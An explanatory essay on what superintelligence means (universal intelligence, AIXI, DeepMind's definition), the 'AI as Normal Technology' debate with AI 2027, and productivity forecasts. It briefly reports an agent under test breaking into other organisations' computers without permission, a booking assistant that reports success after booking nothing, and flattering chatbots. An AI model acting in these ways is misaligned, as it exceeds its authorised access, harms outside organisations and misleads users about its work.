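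Legg and Hutter's partial answer is that any general programming language can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length, so changing the language changes each task's complexity by a limited number of bits. But even a few bits can matter, because ten extra bits reduce a task's weight by a factor of 1,024. They concede that rankings can change, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. Hutter later became more pessimistic. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), he and Jan Leike called the measure "entirely subjective" because it depends so heavily on the choice of language.

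A third agent that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 1 on the three tasks would beat both of the others under any weights. The choice of weights affects which of two agents ranks higher only when each is better than the other at something, so a machine better than people at everything would outrank them under any weights.

However, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any strategy, somebody could program an environment that punishes exactly that strategy. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" Saying yes wins the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

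Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions avoid this problem because they cover only fields or tasks that matter to people, and they allow a few exceptions even among those. This makes them easier to defend than the formula, although the formula looks more rigorous.

The preference for simple environments is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One practical worry is that the tasks people care about most are very complicated. Even if someone could describe running a hospital in only a million bits, the task's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and an agent could fail at it without noticeably lowering its score. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set of tasks too broad could limit it to those of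 current and future human interest, though a strict limit would lose some of the mathematical guarantees. They use the formula as theoretical background for their definition of ASI and don't try to calculate any scores.

### The highest possible score

Hutter had already described the agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. It treats every environment that a program could simulate as a hypothesis about the world and initially gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then works out every future that could follow from each possible action, averages the reward over its hypotheses and takes the action with the highest average.

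In the coin game, AIXI would start with hypotheses about fair coins, biased coins and many stranger possibilities. As the coins landed, it would give more weight to the hypotheses that fitted the results and base its guesses on them. It would also try unfamiliar actions when it expected the information to increase its later rewards, without a separate instruction to explore.

No computer can run AIXI. To find the shortest program that describes something, a computer would in general have to know which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. Even if someone supplied the lengths of these shortest programs, a computer would still have to consider an unmanageable number of futures. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the simplest versions need enormous increases for small gains. Genewein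 and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building a modern engine. AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Researchers have recently extended the theory to deal with this.

AIXI is a description of an agent that is as good as possible at achieving goals in general, and we can also describe lesser agents that come closer and closer to it. This supports the claim that superintelligence is a coherent idea, but it doesn't establish where people fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how a human would score. The brain is specialised for the human senses, and they think some learning algorithms might do surprisingly well in comparison. AIXI therefore doesn't show that anyone can build a machine far above human level.

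The formula also doesn't give any meaning to Wang's phrase "1,000 times smarter". The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. If a person scored even 0.01, no agent could score more than 100 times as high.

### What a digital mind could do that a brain can't

People who think superintelligence is possible as well as coherent usually point to the physical differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which should grow with computing power.

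- **Input and output:** today's language models can take in several books within seconds.
- **Thinking speed:** engineers can use faster chips, or run more of the work in parallel.
- **Memory:** models can already memorise large parts of the internet, and their working memory could become far larger than a person's.
- **Change of hardware:** an AI can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
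- **Lossless copying:** a copy has everything the original has learned, and the owner can pause it, back it up and restart it.
- **Shared learning:** identical copies can pool their experience directly, including the adjustments they make to their networks as they learn.

A hospital that spends fifteen years training a surgeon has to start again with the next trainee. If an AI became equally skilled, its owner could run a thousand copies the same day, given enough chips.

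These advantages could add up to a superintelligence even if no single copy were a genius. Suppose a company built an AI as good as a human expert in every field, and then ran 50,000 copies at ten times human speed. In terms of labour alone, that would match DeepMind's group of experts and its tenfold speed. Genewein and colleagues count a collective like this as a single ASI if it performs well enough. Its success would depend on the task, since searching for a new drug is easier to divide up than writing a good novel. The researchers consider it an open question which problems large groups of AIs can solve.

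Biological minds may have advantages too. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge computer scientist whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks people benefit from communicating slowly. Because they can't pass on everything they know, they have to form compact ideas about the world and each other, which a machine with a fast connection may never need to do. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind authors, doubts that computation alone can discover fundamentally new concepts. A modern model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Lerchner's argument about whether superintelligence is possible would make no sense if the idea were incoherent.

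### Neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

It is incoherent to imagine a superintelligence that can solve any problem, as some people do, because some well-defined problems, including the one Turing studied, have no general method of solution. Genewein and colleagues don't claim that a superintelligence could do this, and they list limits it would face. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Measurements are never perfectly precise, some calculations would take too long on any computer, and building things takes time and materials.

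We can rarely infer from limits like these whether a superintelligence could do a particular task. Probably no computer will ever search every possible game of chess, so even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess. But chess programs play superbly without such a search. Likewise, we can't infer from the theory of computation whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

One of the limits is a problem for DeepMind's own definition. If researchers want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years, they have to wait ten years. So does a superintelligence, unless it can simulate the human body accurately enough, and so it couldn't meet the requirement to do the job ten times faster. The obvious fix is to apply that requirement only to the intellectual part of a task, such as choosing the drug and designing the trial. The definition would then be weaker but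 still usable.

### The moving target

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Their main reason is that biology doesn't fix human ability. A person from the prehistoric savannah could not predict a modern election, but a trained forecaster with much the same brain can do it fairly well using opinion polls and a computer. AI is one more tool, so an advance in AI can also raise the human performance it is compared with. If "human level" keeps rising, it is unclear what "far above human level" means.

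Genewein and colleagues accept the point and take it further. If humans may use any tool they can invent, they can match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. That is why DeepMind's experts are limited to the technology of 2010. Economists similarly compare incomes in 2010 dollars because the value of money changes.

Ten years would probably not be long enough for the experts to build an ASI themselves. As a rough check, thousands of researchers worked on AI between 2010 and 2020, and by the end they had GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text but made elementary mistakes.

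Fixing the date of comparison at 2010 answers the charge of incoherence, but it also changes the question, because Narayanan and Kapoor are interested in what people can do with the tools they will actually have. A machine could easily outperform the experts of 2010 and still be no match for the experts of 2035, who would have powerful AI of their own. Genewein and colleagues mention another definition that fits this concern better, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs about as well alone as it does with a large group of people. This has more or less happened in chess, where even a grandmaster can add very little to the moves of a top program. They prefer the 2010 standard, partly because the alternative might be much harder to meet and partly because it could suggest that people had become obsolete, when people would still have to decide which results were worth having.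 But the alternative is the better test of whether humanity would be outmatched.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions also count against the claim that the idea is incoherent. They agree that AI far exceeds human performance in chess. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions could turn out to be true or false, so it must make sense to call an AI superhuman at forecasting. A superintelligence is a system that is superhuman at nearly every task.

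Their argument about impossibility is better. They believe that good teams with simple tools already forecast almost as accurately as possible, because the rest depends on chance. If most important tasks left so little room for improvement, a machine could perform optimally at everything, and so satisfy Yudkowsky's definition, while being only slightly better than human experts. It would not meet DeepMind's standard, and most people would find it disappointing as a superintelligence. No definition can settle whether most tasks are like chess, where machines far surpass people, or like tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly.

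### Specialised minds

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing AI systems, objects to the word "general". In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and a particular environment. He doubted that a newborn human's brain, placed in the body of an octopus on the seabed, would survive more than a few days.

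Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. For each problem on which a pattern-finding method does well, there is another on which it does badly. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. This is correct, but the unequal weighting makes the measure depend even more on the preference for simplicity.

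The definitions of superintelligence don't depend on that reply. A machine could be just as specialised for the human world as people are and still do better in it, even if it couldn't cope with an octopus's life. Chollet's argument is a good reason not to assume that a system that excels at mathematics will also be good at diplomacy. It limits what we can infer from a test, but it doesn't make the definitions incoherent.

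### Many kinds of ability

Some critics say that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence has many dimensions. Psychologists have long disagreed about how many. Legg and Hutter describe Howard Gardner's theory of seven separate intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ones, and another theory with 120 categories. Charles Spearman, by contrast, found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and inferred that all the tests draw on a single general ability.

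Even if Spearman was right about people, machines may not follow the same pattern. Legg and Hutter note that a programmer could combine separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies. The result might get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless for anything else. Genewein and colleagues concede that two systems with the same universal intelligence can have very different abilities, and that a system might be far above human level at one task and below it at another.

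The comparison is still meaningful despite this objection. It may be impossible to say whether a sprinter or a shot-putter is the better athlete, but someone who runs faster than the sprinter and throws further than the shot-putter is better at both events, and we can see this without combining the results into one number. Definitions of superintelligence make the same kind of comparison for each task. The objection does defeat claims that a system is "smarter than humans" if they don't name the tasks. It also shows why "virtually all" needs a list of exceptions. A system that beat people at 95 tasks out of 100 might seem to qualify, but not if the other five included noticing its own mistakes.

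A different complaint is that a machine might do everything well and still have no real intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how a machine works if it performs well in a wide range of environments. People who find this unsatisfying can speak of ability instead of intelligence, and the results of DeepMind's comparison with the experts would not change.

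### Recognising a superintelligence

A test based directly on Genewein and colleagues' definition would require paying tens of thousands of experts to work for a decade with old computers in competition with an AI. Genewein and colleagues admit that such a test would be completely impractical, and that people who gave an ASI only everyday tasks might not realise it was superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people might not know whether someone had built AGI even after the fact.

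These are problems of measurement. Legg and Hutter compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly a sequence with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but mathematicians keep the definition and look for better tests. The same is true of universal intelligence, which no one can calculate exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a prototype test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and tried it on several artificial agents.

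Part of the human performance needed for the comparison in DeepMind's definition is already known. Large numbers of able people have worked for decades on problems in mathematics, physics, medicine and other fields without solving them. If an AI solved many of these problems, in unrelated fields and in less than a year each, that would be strong evidence of superintelligence. If it kept failing at tasks that ordinary research groups complete, that would be strong evidence against it.

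Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a more specific test, in which an AI is given only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s to see whether it comes up with general relativity. The test would be hard to run fairly because its organisers would have to remove every later trace of relativity from the training data, and far less text survives from before Einstein's theory than developers normally use to train a leading model.

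## The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong to call superintelligence incoherent and still be right about most of what they predict, because their main argument is about what happens after AI becomes more capable. In their September 2025 guide, they describe a long chain of causes between an advance in AI and its effects on society, with many points at which people can step in. They expect the largest effects to take decades, however quickly the technology improves.

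"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" in three ways. It describes today's AI as a tool that people can control. It predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and calls this the median outcome without giving a probability. It recommends that governments treat AI like other powerful technologies, without drastic new measures.

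A government could think superintelligence unlikely and still prepare for it, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. So to support their recommendation, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show not only that superintelligence is unlikely but also that preparing for it would do too much harm. They argue that defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments, which would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

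A normal technology can also have unpredictable effects. Cars and social media changed society in ways that nobody could have worked out from the technology, because the changes depended on how people used it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that harm from flattering chatbots had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted election manipulation by AI hadn't materialised. They also mention a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo tried to describe the world of 2026. His predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

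The most detailed reply comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he argues that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that any claim about what AI can't do will then be irrelevant. He also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument step by step.

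### Four stages and their speed limits

The original essay separates three stages, which are inventing a method, turning it into products and spreading those products through society. Narayanan and Kapoor now divide the last stage into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. The table is adapted from the slides for Narayanan's talk at the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

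| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether users do better with the product | Ability runs ahead of reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety matters |
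| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms change slowly |

Narayanan and Kapoor picture progress in methods as a ladder, on which each rung lets people get a computer to do a new task with less effort. With machine learning, for instance, programmers could often collect examples instead of working out the logic of each task themselves. They think progress slows when researchers crowd around the same ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and for most of the past decade they have relied on a single network design, the transformer. The essay cites a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas had more trouble gaining recognition in fields that published more papers.

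This is the least convincing of the speed limits, because transformers have improved enormously without anyone replacing them. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in methods as much as they liked.

The second speed limit is the work of turning a method into a dependable product. Sometimes this is easy. Language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app, and the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess within hours. But self-driving cars took more than two decades. Their developers also used each improvement in the software to collect better data for the next, but they had to do this on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and changes in economic policy.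 They also warn against judging products by benchmarks such as the bar exam, which AI can pass but which differs from lawyers' daily work.

Alexander replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. In his view, self-driving cars took so long because their software needed far more data than a person does, and future AI may need less. He is right that the amount could fall, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe. American drivers travel very roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so showing from road data that a car is less deadly takes hundreds of millions of miles, however quickly its software learned. Learning from less data would therefore speed up some products much more than others. A programmer can often check code within seconds by running it, which may be one reason AI has advanced faster in programming than in medicine.

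### Adoption by the cautious and the bold

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people often confuse deployment, which makes a product available, with diffusion, which is people using it. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight. But nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor once dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the idea of the internet before they could afford a computer and a connection, whereas today they have to decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it.

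Safety concerns slow adoption further. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's main example is a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Its test predictions were therefore based partly on diagnoses doctors had already made, and that clue was missing when hospitals needed a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

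Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most conservative users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and says this matches what he sees among his own colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures are so far apart that they must measure different habits or different doctors.

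Alexander's argument about early adoption is good, but his argument about adaptation is weaker, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still sees the same number of patients, in the same building, under the same rules. His better point is that his scenario depends on fast adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not by hospitals. AI companies face little regulation and have very skilled users, and the sepsis tool's history gives no reason to expect slow adoption there.

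### Why factories were slow to electrify

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of slow adaptation comes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This was partly because factory owners were set in their ways and partly because electricity at first gave them little reason to change.

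In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of near the shaft, and redesign the building around a production line. Workers had more freedom to make decisions, and owners had to hire and train them differently. Firms in each industry had to learn how to do all this by experiment.

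Many organisations have adopted AI without yet reorganising their work around it. A law firm that drafts contracts faster gains little if its clients take as long as before to approve them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so the remaining delays often come from regulation or other outside constraints. They expect arms races to cancel out some of the gains in law and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, neither is better off and the judge has more to read. Some institutions hardly change at all. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

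However, we can't infer from the history of electricity how long AI will take. A company can reorganise software much faster than it can rebuild a factory, and new firms can design themselves around AI from the start. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence could also help to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI's design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the AI. This is true of a ten-year drug trial but less clearly true of a slow bureaucracy, which a sufficiently persuasive adviser, human or artificial, might speed up.

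### Capability and power

In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor blame the word "intelligence" for much of the confusion about AI, and propose replacing it with two ideas, capability and power. Power is the ability to change one's environment. A top chess program is extremely capable at chess but has no power, while a mediocre official with the authority to close a border has a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but think people can decide how much power to give it. For example, a hospital could use an AI that diagnoses better than any doctor without letting it prescribe drugs.

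Alexander thinks this confuses a simple matter. He recommends a half-serious paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if we go by weight, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compare intelligence across species. It doesn't answer the claim about power, because a very intelligent machine with no access to anything would still be harmless.

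But some capabilities are ways of getting power. The agent that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 used its hacking skill to enter other organisations' computers without permission. AI systems can also gain access by persuading people, earning money or writing software that people come to rely on. The distinction between capability and power is therefore most useful for systems that do what their owners intend, and whether they do so is a separate question from how capable they are.

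The distinction also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect human labour to become superfluous. As AI takes over more tasks, they think a growing share of human work will consist of directing it by specifying what people want, then monitoring and correcting the systems. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over most physical work and people moved on to jobs that hardly existed before, including operating the machines.

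Narayanan's slides use radiology to illustrate how badly experts can misjudge AI's effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than the tasks that make it up, and he doesn't attribute the expected growth to any particular ability at which radiologists still beat AI. The example is a fair warning against confident predictions of job losses, although the decades of growth are also a prediction.

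Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the kind of work people will do, they may be wrong to find it reassuring. If one accountant with AI can do the work of twenty, she might spend all her time directing AI while the other nineteen have to look for other work. Directing an AI can also become a formality, since an executive who always accepts its advice has power in name only. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI.

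### Language models as cultural technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who work across political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, published a related argument in *Science* in 2025. They see large AI models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to see these models as minds at all.

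When a frost destroys part of the coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises and people buy less of it, although few of them know about the frost. The price compresses what thousands of growers and traders know into one number, although a price cannot think. A language model similarly compresses an enormous amount of human writing into a form that people can query. Like a price, it loses a lot of detail but is still a useful summary. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model is smarter than a person, just as it would make little sense to ask this about a library.

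Comparing AI to print makes it easier to see who might gain and lose from AI. Print made some people powerful and put others out of work, and people argued about copyright, censorship and religious authority rather than whether books had minds. The comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions from what people have written. It fits less well when a company trains a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, because the model can then learn methods that nobody wrote down. It also fits less well when an agent pursues a task for days, which a library never does.

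Something that isn't a mind can still be hard to control. Markets have no intentions, but they have caused crises that governments struggled to stop. Farrell and his colleagues therefore give a reason to doubt that AI is a new species, but little reason to think its effects will be mild.

### Whether "normal" is the right word

Many readers of the essay think "normal" understates the change it describes. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell understands the view to be that AI will have substantial consequences but is "wildly unlikely to fundamentally transform the condition of humanity". But Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which did transform the condition of humanity. The word is misleading if a sympathetic reader can think Narayanan and Kapoor are claiming less than they intended.

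They reply that by "normal" they mean only that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that some technologies are abnormal. This leaves open whether electricity is a suitable comparison. People had to operate every earlier general-purpose technology or design every step of what it did. If AI can do more and more of this work, some of the delays that people caused in earlier cases might shrink. We can't estimate from history by how much, because no earlier technology could help solve the problems of its own adoption.

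### What would count against it

When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in the normal-technology essay surged, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. Their thesis isn't that AI will stop improving, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's confidence in it.

This is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test. Part of the difficulty is that "normal technology" refers to two different things. One is a framework, the claim that AI affects society through deployment and that many things outside the AI influence the result. Hardly anyone denies this. Even in *AI 2027*, a superintelligence has to act in the world before it can change anything. We can use a framework this broad to organise the evidence, but not to predict whether the change will take three years or thirty.

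The predictions are much riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation over decades. When *AI 2027* asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they say, they will probably be entirely wrong. According to a comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That commitment is welcome, but it needs a clearer threshold, because the agents of 2026 can do long programming projects and people could argue at length about whether that makes them general assistants.

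### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps met at a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), including Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, then set out eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

The most important of these points depends on what they call strong AGI, which is more demanding than AGI as defined here. It means AI systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next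 decade.

The statement therefore makes the thesis testable, with one complication. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, and they don't believe anyone can build the strong kind in a laboratory. On that definition, only successful use in the world could refute them, not a laboratory's announcement, and by then it might be too late to prepare. They are trying to address this problem with a project that measures when agents reach the level of ability needed for large effects in particular fields.

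Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave medians of 2033 and 2035. These dates were two to four years later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

They agreed much more about the near future. Both thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. These expectations are compatible because benchmarks usually measure average performance on tidy problems, whereas a traveller cares about the one time in fifty when the assistant gets lost on a website, books nothing and reports success.

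The statement describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods", but this shared expectation already looks doubtful. In May 2026, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues gave good reasons for caution. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. It also hadn't reported checking whether the agents had copied existing code, even though students often write simple operating systems and post them online. Still, the researchers accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. Nobody in either camp claims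 that strong AGI has arrived, so both seem to have underestimated how independently AI could work without it.

### Risks that don't wait for adoption

Thompson largely accepts the economic half of the thesis but thinks AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They conceded that the speed limits that delay AI's benefits give little protection against people who misuse it, because an attacker doesn't have to redesign a factory, retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator.

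The guide is less careful on this point, because it treats both benefits and risks as arising when a company deploys AI, not while the company is developing it. But OpenAI was still testing an agent when the agent broke into other organisations' computers in July 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that giving an agent tools and internet access is a kind of deployment, but much of what happens inside an AI company would then count as deployment too, and it would happen long before customers or regulators could slow it down.

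"AI as Normal Technology" favours countering misuse through resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society, for example by repairing vulnerable software. It contrasts this with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and the paper argues that rival states can match the leading models within months. It would require strong justification for measures that restrict companies before anyone has shown harm, burden people who didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking.

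According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the two researchers think laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature. Their position in the Asterisk statement is less hands-off. They support compulsory disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They also agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems, and that governments should watch for rapid, secret improvements in AI.

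They admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that governments that don't may be forced into the drastic measures they want to avoid. This is a problem for the whole thesis. They expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly partly because institutions are slow to change, but they rely on some of the same institutions to build defences quickly.

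## AI as a productivity technology: predictions and measurements

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly, but they don't say how large the effects will be in any given decade. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66% over an entire decade. In an economy producing $50,000 of goods and services per person, the same labour and capital would then produce at most $330 more per person.

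Acemoglu relied on experiments with early language models, so his forecast is now mainly of historical interest. But other economists have used his method with different numbers, which makes it easy to see where they disagree.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu started from Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that relates savings in one part of an economy to total productivity. If a task accounts for 10% of the economy and becomes 20% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 2% (10% × 20%). He therefore had to estimate how much of the economy AI would affect within ten years and how much it would cut costs there.

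Daron Acemoglu estimated how much of the economy AI would affect by multiplying two shares. The first was the share of tasks exposed to AI, which he calculated as 19.9% from other researchers' task-by-task ratings of where language models could save workers a lot of time. The second was the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate, since a firm won't automate a task if the software costs more than the worker. For this he used a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which had found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of exposed tasks. Multiplying the two shares gives about 4.6% of the economy.

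His estimate of the savings came from two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by 40%. In the other, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. The average is 27%. Labour makes up a little more than half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%, and the result is:

19.9% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains, the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and firms will find it harder to use AI for complex tasks that depend on context.

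### What has changed since 2024

The estimate of the savings has changed most. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which workers with AI were 1.81 times as productive as workers without it. Newer models also cut the time per task by about 8% a year. If that continued for five years, the midpoint of the ten-year forecast, tasks would take 66% as long as they do with current models, and workers with AI would be about 2.75 times as productive as those without it, a gain of 175.1%. The paper multiplies this gain by the 19.9% of tasks that are exposed and by labour's 57% share of costs, which gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

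Most of this increase comes from two changes to the method. The calculation omits the 23%, which amounts to assuming that firms will use AI for every exposed task. It also uses a productivity gain where Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive has a productivity gain of 175%, but still needs 36% of the original time, so the saving is 64%.

The table shows how much each change matters. It uses a labour share of 57% throughout, so the result from Acemoglu's own inputs is slightly above the 0.66% he published.

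| Inputs | Exposed tasks | Profitable to automate | Labour saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's, from 2024 | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| New saving | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
| New saving, and firms automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 7.2% |
| The same, with the productivity gain instead of the saving | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 20% |

Better AI on its own raises the forecast from 0.7% to 1.7%. The share of tasks that firms find profitable to automate matters more. The 23% figure is a poor estimate for language models because a company may have to install cameras and train a vision system for a single workplace, whereas thousands of companies can use the same language model over the internet. However, 100% is certainly too high. The theorem is only approximate when savings are this large, so the bottom rows are rough estimates.

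The share of exposed tasks is uncertain too, because it depends on the threshold researchers choose. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which uses Acemoglu's framework, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job in which AI could automate 45% of the activities would count as unexposed, even though its employer could save a lot of money.

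The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with less than 0.1 in Acemoglu's forecast. Over ten years, their estimate adds up to about 7%. Economists using similar methods can therefore differ by a factor of ten, even when none of them assumes that AI will become superintelligent.

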